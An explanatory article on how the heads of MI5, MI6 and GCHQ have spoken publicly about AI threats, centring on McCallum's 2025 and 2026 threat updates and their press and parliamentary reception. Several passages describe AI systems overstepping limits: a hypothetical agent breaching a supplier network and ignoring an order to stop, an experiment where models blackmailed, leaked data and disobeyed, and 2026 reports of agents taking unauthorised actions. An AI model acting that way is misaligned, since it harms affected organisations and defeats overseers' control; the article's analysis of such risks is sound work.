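# British intelligence chiefs' public statements on AI threats

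## Who speaks for British intelligence, and in what form

The United Kingdom has three secret intelligence services: MI5, which works against threats inside the country; MI6, which spies abroad; and GCHQ, which intercepts communications and defends computer networks. For most of the twentieth century, governments barely acknowledged them. Their heads now speak in public a few times a year, and since 2023 they have devoted a growing share of their remarks to artificial intelligence (AI). At first they warned about spies, terrorists and criminals using AI. By December 2026 they were also warning that AI systems might move beyond human control.

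### The three services and their heads

MI5's formal name is the Security Service. Its officers investigate terrorism and what British officials call state threats, meaning hostile acts by foreign governments short of war, such as espionage, sabotage and political interference. They cannot arrest anyone, so they work with the police to bring cases to court. They also advise organisations on how to protect themselves, according to the College for National Security's *Guide to the UK National Security Community* (2025), a handbook that officials wrote for other officials. The analysts in two joint centres who assess terrorist and state threats reach their judgements independently but ultimately report to MI5's Director General.

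MI6 is the common name for the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS). It gathers intelligence overseas, largely from human sources, and works against terrorists, hostile states and cyberattackers.

GCHQ, the Government Communications Headquarters, is Britain's signals intelligence agency. Its staff access and analyse the communications of Britain's adversaries, and sometimes disrupt them. Its defensive arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), helps companies and the public withstand cyberattacks. The Queen opened the NCSC in February 2017, and Hannigan (2019), a memoir by the GCHQ director who oversaw its creation, describes how it came about. The NCSC has its own chief executive, Richard Horne, who gives his own speeches, including one at the launch of the NCSC (2026) Annual Review. GCHQ publishes much of what it tells the public about AI under the NCSC's name.

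The Home Secretary answers for MI5, and the Foreign Secretary for MI6 and GCHQ. William Hague, who was Foreign Secretary when he gave the speech in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Securing our future*, added that he did so under the Prime Minister's overall authority. The heads themselves are officials. Seven people have held the three posts since the start of 2018:

| Post | Holder | Term |
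|---|---|---|
| Director General of MI5 | Sir Andrew Parker | April 2013 to April 2020 |
| | Sir Ken McCallum | since April 2020 |
| Chief of MI6 | Sir Alex Younger | November 2014 to September 2020 |
| | Sir Richard Moore | October 2020 to September 2025 |
| | Blaise Metreweli | since October 2025 |
| Director of GCHQ | Sir Jeremy Fleming | April 2017 to May 2023 |
| | Anne Keast-Butler | since May 2023 |

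Headlines about "Britain's spy chief" can mean the head of MI5, GCHQ or MI6. The latest holders of all three posts were in office at the end of 2026. McCallum gave MI5's annual speech on 13 October, which Reuters summarised in Al-Monitor's *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). On 2 December, *GCHQ appoints Paul Chichester as first Tech Fellow* (Martin, 2026) quoted Keast-Butler, GCHQ's director, on the appointment. Metreweli addressed a conference in Doha on 5 December. She is the first woman to lead MI6, as Al-Monitor's *UK spy chief urges collective action over AI 'peril'* (2026) noted, and she previously ran the service's technology branch, which is relevant to her remarks on AI.

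### How secret services came to speak in public

British officials call something "avowed" when the state openly admits it. Martin (2026), in *UK appoints new commander of National Cyber Force*, describes avowal as the formal process of publicly acknowledging an intelligence figure's identity. By extension, an avowed statement is one that a secret service makes openly in its own name, whereas nobody has to stand by a leak or a newspaper story that cites "security sources".

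Until 1989 no Act of Parliament governed MI5, and ministers ran it by directive. In a written parliamentary answer recorded in Hansard (1984), Margaret Thatcher told an MP that a directive to MI5's Director General defined the Home Secretary's responsibilities for the service. MI6 was even more secret, and the government did not confirm its existence until 1992, 83 years after its foundation. The Security Service Act of 1989 gave MI5 a legal basis, and the *Intelligence Services Act* (1994) did the same for MI6 and GCHQ. The 1994 Act also created a committee of parliamentarians to oversee all three.

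The same statutes limit what the chiefs can disclose. Under the 1989 Act, MI5's head must ensure that the service discloses information only as far as necessary for its work, for fighting serious crime or for criminal proceedings. The European Court of Human Rights set out that duty in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, a case about mass surveillance. The heads of MI6 and GCHQ have a similar duty. A chief who wants to support a warning with a real case must therefore decide whether disclosing it would be lawful as well as persuasive, which is one reason the speeches often give few examples.

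Stella Rimington, the first head of MI5 whose name the government announced on appointment, gave a televised lecture in June 1994. The other two services did not follow until October 2010, when Sir Iain Lobban of GCHQ spoke about cyber security at a London think tank. Later that month, Sir John Sawers became the first serving chief of MI6 to give a public speech.

MI5 has since gone furthest in making public statements routine. McCallum promised in his first speech as Director General that the service would "reach out in new ways to the public we serve". In MI5's *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update 2021* (2021), delivered that July, he argued that people deserve to know what shapes MI5's priorities and that the threats now affect more of their lives. He also wanted more of them to apply for jobs, so the speeches are partly recruitment advertising. By then he had done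 a radio interview with a senior police officer and a question-and-answer session on Instagram.

The annual threat update is the MI5 Director General's public speech on threats to the United Kingdom. McCallum gave one in November 2022, which he called "our annual public update" in MI5's *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update* (2022), but did not give one in 2023. The Week's *What are the main security threats facing the UK?* described the next as the first since 2022. He delivered it in October 2024 at a counter-terrorism centre in London, according to techUK's *MI5 Director General gives latest threat update* (2024), a summary by a technology trade body. The updates of 16 October 2025 and 13 October 2026 took place at Thames House, MI5's headquarters.

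MI6 and GCHQ have no such regular event. Their heads speak at universities, think tanks and conferences when an occasion suits them. An Associated Press report in Newsday, *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead* (2026), called Metreweli's Doha speech "a rare public outing". Because these speeches are irregular, it is risky to read much into a year in which one of the services said nothing publicly about AI.

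### The forms a statement takes

A prepared speech is the easiest kind of statement to check because the speaker settles the wording beforehand and the service usually publishes it. MI6 (2025), for instance, posted a notice of Metreweli's speech of 15 December 2025 with a link to the government's website. A published text also lets readers notice omissions. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* (2026), the extremism specialist Farah Pandith pointed out that McCallum's October 2026 speech never used the word "hate".

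Answers to journalists are less carefully worded than a prepared speech because the speaker has to find the words on the spot. An answer may go further than the speech did, or retreat from it. News agencies often combine the two in one report. The Reuters summary that Al-Monitor carried covers both McCallum's speech and the questions that followed, so a remark quoted there could come from either, which makes it harder to judge how firmly MI5 holds a view.

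Signed articles are rare. In September 2024 Richard Moore and William Burns, then director of the American Central Intelligence Agency, published one together in the *Financial Times*. Intelligence chiefs can draft an article as carefully as a speech and face no questions afterwards, but every sentence in a joint article has to suit both agencies. The heads also issue short written statements about particular events. MI5's *News and Speeches* page lists one by McCallum in December 2025 on an inquiry into the Northern Ireland conflict, and another in March 2026 on a tribunal case.

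A published assessment gives an organisation's judgement, rather than one person's, about what is happening or what will happen next. Analysts reach that judgement by weighing secret reports, diplomatic cables and open sources. The College for National Security describes assessment as adding the "so what?" to intelligence. Most British assessments stay secret, including those that the Joint Intelligence Committee, a group of senior officials, endorses for ministers. The main public exceptions on AI come from the NCSC.

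Intelligence chiefs give evidence to Parliament mainly through the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose nine members come from both Houses. The committee's *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) says its remit includes the services' policies, spending, administration and operations. The heads of all three services gave evidence together on television in November 2013, but they normally do so in private, and the committee removes sensitive passages from what it publishes. The public therefore gets this evidence second-hand and often late. Its one advantage over every other form is that the questions come from people with access to secret material.

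### The probability yardstick

Published assessments also differ from speeches in how they express probability. When British intelligence analysts write that something is "likely", they mean a particular range of probability on a scale called the probability yardstick. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who leads a profession of more than 1,700 government analysts, is responsible for the scale.

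| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

Because there are gaps between the ranges, analysts do not have to argue over whether a chance is 76% or 79%. "Realistic possibility" means that analysts think an event is slightly less likely than not. It is the term that most often misleads outsiders, because it sounds like a warning that the event is coming. The yardstick does not measure the quality of the evidence. Analysts state their confidence separately, and they can call an event "likely" on thin information.

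None of this binds officials when they give speeches. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, an account by the defence think tank RUSI of a lecture by the NCSC's chief executive, uses "likely" twice in one sentence. It appears once in his warning that advances in AI are likely to accelerate the threat, and once in the NCSC's assessment that by 2028 attackers will likely use AI to exploit known weaknesses in old technology across critical infrastructure, such as power and water. Because the 2028 forecast is an assessment, it is reasonable to read "likely" there as 55–75%. In the warning, the word may have only its everyday meaning. The phrase Metreweli used in Doha, "potentially catastrophic risks", is not on the scale. It describes how bad the outcome could be without indicating how probable it is.

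### The basic AI terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a frontier model of 2023 would not count as one in 2026.

An autonomous AI system, which developers usually call an agent, works on a task over many steps without a person approving each one. Someone might ask it to find and repair the faults in a company's software, then come back the next day to see what it has done.

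Misuse is harm done by people who use AI as a tool, such as spies, terrorists or criminals. Loss of control is harm that arises because an AI system acts outside what its makers or users can oversee or stop. If a criminal tells an AI system to break into a hospital's computer network and it obeys, that is misuse. It is loss of control if the hospital's own security staff ask the system to test their defences, and it also breaks into a supplier's network to help it finish the test and carries on after they order it to stop. Only the first case involves someone who meant harm, whom investigators can look for.

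*MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026) describes how concerns about both misuse of AI and loss of control over it came up in London in the same week of October 2026. MI5 warned about AI and biological weapons. A representative of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, gave evidence to MPs but could not give them an assurance about "rogue AI", a loose name for systems that have slipped out of control.

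Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. It is hard partly because developers train a model on examples and feedback rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and the tests they then run can miss problems. Better alignment would make loss of control less likely. It would do less to prevent misuse, because a system that does what its user intends would also help a terrorist, unless its developers had trained it to refuse.

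### Public statements bearing on AI, 2018 to 2026

- 3 December 2018: Alex Younger, MI6, speech at the University of St Andrews
- February 2021: GCHQ, published paper on the ethics of AI
- 30 November 2021: Richard Moore, MI6, speech at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, London
- 19 July 2023: Richard Moore, MI6, speech in Prague
- 14 November 2023: NCSC, Annual Review 2023
- 24 January 2024: NCSC, published assessment of AI's near-term effect on the cyber threat
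- 14 May 2024: Anne Keast-Butler, GCHQ, speech at the CYBERUK conference, Birmingham
- 7 September 2024: Richard Moore, MI6, and William Burns, CIA, signed article in the *Financial Times*
- 7 May 2025: NCSC, published assessment of AI's effect on the cyber threat to 2027
- 16 October 2025: Ken McCallum, MI5, annual threat update, London
- 15 December 2025: Blaise Metreweli, MI6, speech in London
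- 13 October 2026: Ken McCallum, MI5, annual threat update and answers to journalists, London
- November 2026: Richard Horne, NCSC, speech launching the Annual Review 2026
- 5 December 2026: Blaise Metreweli, MI6, speech at the Doha Forum

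## MI5's 2025 warning about AI that evades human control

Sir Ken McCallum gave MI5's annual threat update on 16 October 2025. An attack on a Manchester synagogue had killed two people a fortnight earlier, and in September prosecutors had dropped charges against two men accused of spying for China. McCallum made late changes to the speech to reflect both events, according to the BBC's *MI5 operating in new era of terror and state threats, says chief*. Most of the speech was about terrorists, Russia, Iran and China. Near the end he came to "one last risk I can't ignore" and spoke about AI for roughly two minutes. He devoted half of that time to AI systems that might escape human control, a subject he does not seem to have raised in any earlier update.

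### The AI passage in order

Hull & Humber Chamber, a local business group, posted a copy of the full text online as *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (2025). McCallum began with two sentences on misuse. He said that would-be terrorists "already try to harness AI" for propaganda, weapons research and reconnaissance of targets, and that state actors exploit it to manipulate elections and improve their cyberattacks.

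He then turned to the benefits of AI, which MI5's officers use to pick out the one image showing a gun from a large collection and to find a phrase in suspects' messages that reveals an assassination plot.

He introduced loss of control with a play on the word "human". He said MI5 had spent more than a century out-innovating its "human – sometimes inhuman – adversaries". While still dealing with current threats, it now also had to "scope out the next frontier", which he described as "potential future risks". The danger he had in mind was AI that was "non-human", acted autonomously and "may evade human oversight and control".

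He said he would choose his words carefully because of the danger of hype. He was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios" and was "on the whole, a tech optimist". But AI was advancing so fast, he said, that people would expect MI5, GCHQ and the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, to be thinking about what "Defending the Realm" might require in future years. The phrase echoes MI5's motto. He finished by saying that AI might never "mean" harm but that it would be "reckless" to ignore its potential to cause harm, and added that "we're on the case".

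### What he asserted and what he only held possible

Only the first half of the passage describes what McCallum said was already happening. He said that terrorists "try" to use AI for weapons research, so they may have got nothing useful from it. He was firmer about states, but he named no state, election or attack, and he did not claim that anyone had changed an election result. Nobody could check either statement from the speech alone.

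McCallum asserted much less about loss of control. His phrase contains three hedges, "potential", "future" and "may", and arguably a fourth, "risks". None of them is a term on the probability yardstick, so the phrase is consistent with a chance of one in three or one in ten thousand.

The word "future" implies that he did not think AI systems were evading human control in October 2025. A House of Lords Library briefing, written for a debate that his remarks prompted, reported a consensus among experts that current systems could not undermine human control. The briefing drew on the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that 30 countries had commissioned. The report also found that some systems were beginning to show "rudimentary versions" of the abilities they would need to do so.

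The same briefing describes two ways of losing control of AI. In the passive kind, people stop supervising a system properly because it works too fast or too opaquely for them to follow, or because they trust it too much. In the active kind, the system itself works against supervision. Although McCallum hedged his warning, the word "evade" fits the active kind better because it implies that the system does something to escape control. The active kind is also more disputed. Experts disagreed about when it would become a serious risk, and some doubted that it ever would.

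He said that AI may never "mean" harm (the inverted commas are in the published text), seemingly to make the point that a system could do damage without anything like malice. The Lords Library cites an experiment in which researchers gave autonomous AI models harmless business goals inside a simulated company. Under pressure, some of the models resorted to blackmail, leaked sensitive information and disobeyed commands. Nobody had asked them to do this, and it did not require malice, because these were ways of reaching their goals.

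McCallum said that he was not "forecasting" Hollywood scenarios, which is weaker than saying that they could not happen. He did not say which scenarios he meant. They presumably include machines exterminating humanity, but it is much less clear whether they include an AI system that copies itself onto outside computers and resists deletion.

McCallum's claim to be a technology optimist describes his own outlook and has no bearing on the size of the risk. He probably made it to stop people from taking the warning as general hostility to AI at a time when ministers were promoting the industry. He evidently expected some of his audience to find the subject silly. He used three sentences, totalling 34 words, to say how he should not be taken, and one sentence of 32 words to name the risk.

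McCallum used "reckless", the strongest word in the passage, to describe ignoring the danger, which does not imply that he thought the danger likely. Ignoring an improbable risk can be reckless if the damage would be bad enough, which is why householders insure against fire. His sentence also covered AI's potential to cause harm of any kind, so even someone who thought loss of control was a fantasy could have agreed with it.

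McCallum said very little about work under way. He said the public "would expect" three organisations to be thinking deeply, but only "We're on the case" claimed that any work was happening, and he mentioned no team, budget or finding. Of the three, the AI Security Institute (AISI) was the one whose work outsiders could inspect. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published two months after the speech, says its staff had been evaluating frontier systems since November 2023.

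### How much of the speech it took up

The speech is about 2,750 words long. The figures below exclude McCallum's opening tributes to victims of terrorism and his general remarks on state threats, which are not about any particular country.

| Subject | Words | Share of the speech |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | 449 | 16% |
| Russia | 438 | 16% |
| AI (all) | 293 | 11% |
| China | 248 | 9% |
| Iran | 178 | 6% |
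| *Within AI:* loss of control | 150 | 5% |
| *Within AI:* benefits and MI5's own use | 87 | 3% |
| *Within AI:* misuse by terrorists and states | 28 | 1% |

McCallum gave AI as a whole more words than China, and loss of control almost as many as Iran. More surprisingly, he gave loss of control, which he described as a future risk, over five times as many words as AI misuse, which he said was already happening. This is partly because misuse needed less introduction. He had just told the audience that technology enables every modern threat, and MI5 already investigates terrorists, whether or not they use AI. The idea of a threat with no person behind it took longer to explain, and he added disclaimers.

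Word counts are a poor guide to priorities because the sections contain different kinds of information. In the 178 words on Iran, McCallum said that MI5 had tracked more than twenty potentially lethal plots in a year. The section on terrorism mentions 19 late-stage plots disrupted since the start of 2020 and gives the ages of people arrested. The 150 words on loss of control contain no cases or figures. He also didn't ask his listeners to do anything about it, although a few minutes earlier he had referred businesses to two official websites for advice on sabotage, theft and hacking.

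In his closing survey of the year, he said MI5 faced more volume and variety of threat "from terrorists and state actors" than he had ever seen. He did not include AI, and came closest to it in a line about lifting "our gaze to anticipate the next generation of threats and risks". The structure of the speech therefore places loss of control among the risks MI5 was preparing for, well apart from its daily casework.

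### What McCallum had said about AI before

McCallum did not mention AI in his July 2021 update. He was worried instead about end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the company that runs a messaging service from reading its users' messages. He gave it a section of its own and accused Facebook of planning to hand "a gift to the terrorists". He also said, in the text that MI5 published, that none of the threats he had described was "capable of destroying life as we know it in the UK".

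Ken McCallum, MI5's director general, did not mention AI in his November 2022 speech either. The closest he came was a promise to improve how MI5 obtains and analyses data, through partnerships with bodies such as the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. He wanted the service to value data scientists as much as the officers who run agents, according to MI5's text of the speech. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later, and security officials then had to have a view on AI.

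McCallum spoke in October 2023 at Stanford University in California, where the heads of the Five Eyes' domestic security services appeared together in public for the first time. The Five Eyes is the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Their main subject was the theft of technology, above all by China, and McCallum first mentioned AI as a technology worth stealing. He said that states that led in AI, quantum computing and synthetic biology would "have the power to shape all our futures" (quoted in The National, *MI5 chief warns of raised threat of Iranian terror attacks in UK*, 2023).

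He also talked about misuse. Counter Terror Business, a trade publication, quoted him as saying that a range of actors, not only hostile intelligence services, could use AI to influence public opinion. He said it also risked "enabling terrorism and the spread of dangerous knowledge". Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, told the meeting that people had already used AI to get around safeguards and look up how to build a bomb. McCallum was more tentative. Fox News reported that he said "no one has a monopoly of wisdom" on AI, and that dealing with it required partnerships with companies and between countries.

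The two sentences on misuse in 2025 largely restated what he had said at Stanford, where he made very similar points about propaganda, elections and weapons research. None of the remarks reporters quoted from that meeting was about an AI system acting on its own.

It is less clear whether McCallum's October 2024 update mentioned loss of control. In techUK's summary, AI appears only as a tool that MI5 uses "lawfully and ethically" to detect threats in large volumes of information. The summary may have left out a passing remark, but techUK, a trade body for technology companies, had good reason to include a warning that AI might escape control. On that evidence, loss of control was new to McCallum's updates in 2025.

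The British state was already aware of this risk. Two weeks after the Stanford meeting, the United Kingdom hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and signed a declaration with the other countries there. The Lords Library quotes the declaration's warning about "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The government set up AISI at the same summit, and one of the institute's jobs is to look for behaviour that could lead to loss of control. In July 2025, eleven weeks before McCallum spoke, the research organisation RAND published a government-commissioned report on how to respond if control failed. RAND's researchers recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it.

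Security specialists outside government had also raised the concern. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary for the think tank RUSI, argued that an AI system working inside an organisation can betray it much as a disloyal employee can. They thought that the methods for dealing with untrustworthy staff should be adapted to such systems. They described the risk much more boldly than McCallum did, as "here, now, and overwhelmingly likely to grow".

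### How reporters told it

Most of the coverage on the day focused on other subjects. The Associated Press report, *UK's MI5 chief calls China a security threat as officials trade blame* (Lawless, 2025), led with the collapsed spying case and closed with three sentences on "out-of-control AI". Reuters's main story, which AL-Monitor published as *UK facing growing threat from Russia, Iran, and terrorists, MI5 chief says* (2025), led with hostile states and terrorism. The BBC gave AI one sentence near the end, about its benefits and the recklessness of ignoring harm, and did not mention that McCallum had talked about systems beyond human control.

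Two news agencies ran separate stories on the AI passage. At Reuters, Holden (2025) opened by saying that AI systems acting without human control "could one day pose a security threat", which is a fair paraphrase. He explained the Hollywood reference by citing *The Terminator*, a film McCallum had not named. When he shortened the quotations, he cut the line about technology optimism. He also removed GCHQ and AISI from the list of organisations thinking about the problem, so MI5 appeared to be doing it alone. The headline of Insurance Journal's *UK Spy Chief Warns of AI Danger, Though Not Disaster-Movie Doom* (2025) kept both the warning and the disclaimer.

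The Press Association, the British domestic news agency, was less cautious. According to its report, carried by The Independent as *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI* (2025) and by the radio station LBC, British spies had "begun work on tackling" the potential risk from "rogue" AI. McCallum had not used the word "rogue". His phrase "We're on the case" gives some support to "begun work", but thinking about what defence might one day require is not the same as tackling the risk. The agency also quoted nearly the whole passage, so readers could correct the impression given by its first line.

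The least cautious version of the warning appeared in a foreign headline. *Warning from British intelligence on AI* (2025), on the English pages of the Greek news site Protothema, continued its headline with "It can escape human oversight and control", which presents a future possibility as a present ability. The article itself kept the words "could one day".

More strangely, CNN left out McCallum's sentence about autonomous systems. Paton Walsh (2025), in *'A new era'*, quoted the sentence on terrorists' use of AI, then the three remarks that were there to qualify the missing sentence: the caution about hype, the Hollywood disclaimer and the line about AI never "meaning" harm. As a result, McCallum seems to be telling people not to get carried away about terrorists using chatbots. A year later, Paton Walsh and a colleague put AI in the opening sentence of their report on the next update,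 which Egypt Independent ran as *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026).

### What politicians did with it

On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, opened a short House of Lords debate on whether advanced AI would stay "safe and controllable". His formal question quoted McCallum's phrase in full, but in his speech he left out the words "potential future", according to the transcript on the website Parallel Parliament (2026). He also spoke about human extinction and asked the government to prevent the development of superintelligence, a hypothetical AI better than people at every mental task, though McCallum had mentioned neither extinction nor superintelligence. Fairfax thanked ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, for helping him prepare the speech.

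Campaigners found the quotation useful, probably because the head of MI5 sells no AI and has a reputation for sobriety. They already had plenty of warnings from scientists and from the heads of AI companies, but sceptics can accuse the company heads of advertising their own products. Baroness Harding, another Conservative, alluded in passing to the MI5 chief's standing when she spoke of fears "expressed by the head of MI5 no less".

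Lord Leong, replying for the government, read the warning differently. He said it was not about "panic or science fiction scenarios" and that it "focused on responsibility". The first point is close to what McCallum said, but the second is Leong's own interpretation, since McCallum had not discussed who was responsible for what. Leong added that AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models and that its alignment project would give out up to £15 million for research.

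Two weeks later the Liberal Democrat Earl Russell told the House that McCallum had warned against ignoring AI's "ability to implement harm", particularly from autonomous systems "free of human oversight" (also on Parallel Parliament, 2026). McCallum had said "potential", not "ability", and had spoken of systems that may evade human oversight. Another peer quoted the phrase with all its hedges in an exchange recorded in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, and also quoted a much starker line from AISI about a worst case of "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control".

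### A change of view, or routine scanning?

On one reading, McCallum was only doing what officials call horizon scanning, which means looking for trouble before it arrives, as security services are supposed to do. The phrase "scope out" suggests work that has barely started, and he presented it as something any sensible person would expect of MI5. Ministers had accepted since 2023 that loss of control was a risk worth studying, so he was cautiously repeating settled government policy. If MI5 had learned something alarming, it might have asked for new powers or advised the companies that were putting autonomous systems to work.

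The case for a real change starts with McCallum's choice to raise the subject at all, in a week when journalists wanted to ask him about China. He could have discussed only misuse and MI5's own tools, as he had in effect done before. Instead he gave half of the AI passage to the possibility of AI escaping human control, though he plainly thought the idea might expose him to ridicule. He also treated it as MI5's business, when until then the government had, in public at least, left the question to AISI and the technology department.

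These readings concern different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. The text is decent evidence that MI5 had broadened its idea of a threat to include one with no hostile person behind it. It is very weak evidence that MI5 had come to think loss of control was likely, because McCallum avoided saying so. Peers who cited him as support for that second claim relied on something he had not said.

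Later events suggest that he meant the 2025 warning seriously. In October 2026 he announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre (AITAC), according to *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026). However, the centre may reflect what AI systems did in the year between the two speeches more than what MI5 already believed in 2025.

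## MI5's 2026 speech: bioweapons, and AI as a risk in itself

McCallum gave his next annual threat update at Thames House on 13 October 2026, and this time he described AI as part of MI5's current work. He said it was "already supercharging" some threats, according to the CNN report in Egypt Independent. The misuse he feared most was terrorists making biological weapons with AI's help. He also argued that AI was a risk in itself, even with no terrorist or hostile state using it.

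AI was more central to this speech than to McCallum's previous one, in which he left it until near the end. One of his main themes in 2026 was resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. According to Farah Pandith's commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, he divided resilience into critical infrastructure, society and technology, with AI as the main concern in the third.

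### Cyberattacks, propaganda and attack planning

McCallum said AI was "supercharging the cybersecurity contest between attackers and defenders", as quoted in Reuters' Al-Monitor summary. He was describing a contest in which both sides get stronger, without implying that either is winning. An AI system that finds a flaw in a company's software helps both criminals who want to exploit it and the company's engineers who want to repair it. Attackers have an advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to repair all of them on every machine. Defenders can at least start first if the developer gives them early access to a new model. CNN's headline, about AI supercharging "rising threats", covered only the attackers' side.

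Of his claims about AI, this one had the most public support. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), an essay by campaigners against building superhuman AI, says that by March 2026 the AI company Anthropic had found nation-state-level hacking ability in its Mythos model. In April the company announced Project Glasswing, which the essay describes as an attempt to head off a cybersecurity crisis. McCallum's own example of a serious cyberattack was one on Polish energy infrastructure, which he blamed on Russia. CNN's account of it does not mention AI.

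He also said that AI was producing propaganda tailored to individuals. A propagandist used to make one leaflet or video for thousands of people, most of whom ignored it. A propagandist with a language model can write a different message for each reader, based on what that reader already resents. Pandith thought that any militant group with internet access could now do this. Her example was News Harvest, a programme that Islamic State supporters made after the 2024 attack on a concert hall in Russia. Its newsreader was AI-generated and wore a helmet and combat fatigues. The programme shows how cheap production has become, but every viewer saw the same broadcast, so it is not an example of tailoring.

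More propaganda also doesn't necessarily change more minds, and McCallum had doubts about how much earlier campaigns had achieved. That week the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, had said that Russia interfered in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat* (Adler, 2026) quotes McCallum as saying that Russian trolls "didn't appear to do all that much at various points over the years". Those trolls were mostly people writing the material themselves, and AI could make their successors more effective, but nobody can infer that from the volume of material alone.

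McCallum said that MI5 had come across terrorists "seeking to exploit AI to improve reconnaissance and attack methodologies", and that drones with AI added "a new twist". Reuters reported that MI5 had "caught" potential attackers doing this, which could suggest that AI use led to their arrest but may mean only that investigators noticed it. Like "try" in 2025, "seeking to" leaves open whether AI helped them. Someone who asks a chatbot about a building's entrances may learn nothing that he couldn't have learned from a map and a visit. The summary at the top of Khanna's report dropped the hedge and described terrorists as "already exploiting AI for attack capabilities".

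He seems to have said little about what AI adds to a drone. The main possibility is that AI could let the drone navigate or recognise a target without a pilot's radio signal, which defenders would otherwise jam. Elsewhere in the speech he mentioned an attempt to destroy a cargo plane in Germany with a drone carrying explosives, and a man charged with preparing to sabotage a drone factory in Swindon. CNN did not report a role for AI in either case.

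### Bioweapons

McCallum said that AI could "change the stakes" on biological weapons (CNA, *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*, 2026). He worried that terrorists might use it to develop such weapons or even create new pathogens, though he said nobody had yet realised this potential. He was therefore ranking the danger by how bad it could be, placing it above propaganda and reconnaissance, which are already happening.

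According to CNN, he was concerned that AI could give a "capability uplift" to fairly unsophisticated attackers unless governments put effective "guardrails" around the technology. AI safety researchers use "uplift" to mean the extra ability a person gets from a model, beyond what they could manage with textbooks and a search engine. This is the right thing to measure because a model doesn't make anyone more dangerous by repeating information available in any library.

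For AI to cause a biological attack, someone would have to want to commit one, and a model would have to give that person an ability they lacked. They would also have to overcome practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials and doing careful laboratory work. Safeguards would have to fail too, including the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. McCallum's sentence covers the added ability and the failure of safeguards, but not the practical obstacles. Many arguments about AI and bioweapons are about whether those obstacles would still stop an amateur with expert advice on call.

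EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* reported the speech alongside test results from AISI. The institute found that models had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid from start to finish. A plasmid is a small loop of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells, and designing one is routine in ordinary research.

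This fits McCallum's statement that the danger was not yet real, and it gives some reason to doubt that a novice could get very far with those models. But it offers little reassurance about later ones, because the test covered particular models at one time, and the same testers had found the models improving. The finding is also limited to design. A model that cannot do a whole job alone could still correct the mistakes of a person who does most of it.

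The point about low sophistication matters because some of the people MI5 now investigates are very young. McCallum said that extreme right-wing terrorism tends to "skew young" and that MI5 had recently investigated a 13-year-old in the UK, according to Anadolu's *UK faces rising threat from far-right terrorism, warns MI5 chief*. The investigation helped a foreign partner prevent a lethal attack. Nothing in the report suggests that the child had used AI or was interested in biology, but the case shows that someone can have serious violent contacts or intentions without any training. Lack of skill currently limits what most such people can do. If AI made up for some of that lack, more people might become capable of a mass-casualty attack, even if the number who wanted to commit one stayed the same.

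MI5 would also find such a person harder to detect than a group. Members of a group recruit, argue and message each other, which gives investigators evidence to find. A person who gets expert help from a model may not need accomplices. A company can record and report what they do on its online service, but not what they do with a model downloaded to their own computer. This is probably why McCallum spoke of guardrails as well as investigations. Stopping the help at its source depends on governments and AI companies, which MI5 does not control. Guardrails could also hinder medical research, which, as EconoTimes noted, uses the same tools.

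In 2021 McCallum said publicly that none of the threats he described could destroy life as we know it in the UK. A new pathogen that spread easily and killed many of those it infected plausibly could. His earlier warnings about AI and weapons could have referred to home-made bombs.

### The argument that AI is a risk in itself

McCallum then turned to AI as a risk in its own right. He said, in substance, that people had never before faced an actor cleverer than themselves, and that this truly new problem deserved serious attention. This paraphrase draws on 观察者网's *英国军情五处将伊朗、俄罗斯和人工智能列为威胁* (2026), the news site Guancha's Chinese version of the Reuters summary.

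He gave this in two or three sentences, so some of the argument is implicit. Written out in full, it would go something like this:

1. Developers have built, or will build, AI systems more intelligent than people.
2. Such a system would be an actor, in the sense that it would pursue goals over time and choose its own means.
3. An actor that can outthink people can get round the controls they place on it.
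4. Developers cannot be sure that the system's goals will match what people intend.
5. Nothing in human history shows how people would fare against such an actor.
6. Therefore such systems are a risk even if no hostile person uses them, and the risk deserves serious attention.

The first, fifth and sixth steps are close to what he said. The word "actor" implies the second, and the idea of outthinking implies the third. The fourth is a claim about alignment, which the appeal to history cannot establish. A system far cleverer than people that reliably shared their goals would have no reason to evade them, and might benefit them more than anything else ever has. So most of the disagreement about AI as a risk in itself is about whether developers can align such a system and, just as important, whether they could tell if they had failed.

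Events in the months before the speech made it harder to be confident about that. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions, some against other organisations' computers. Yudkowsky and colleagues complained that OpenAI had been slow to disclose what its agents did, and said METR's August report showed that the agents' actions were worse than the first announcements had implied.

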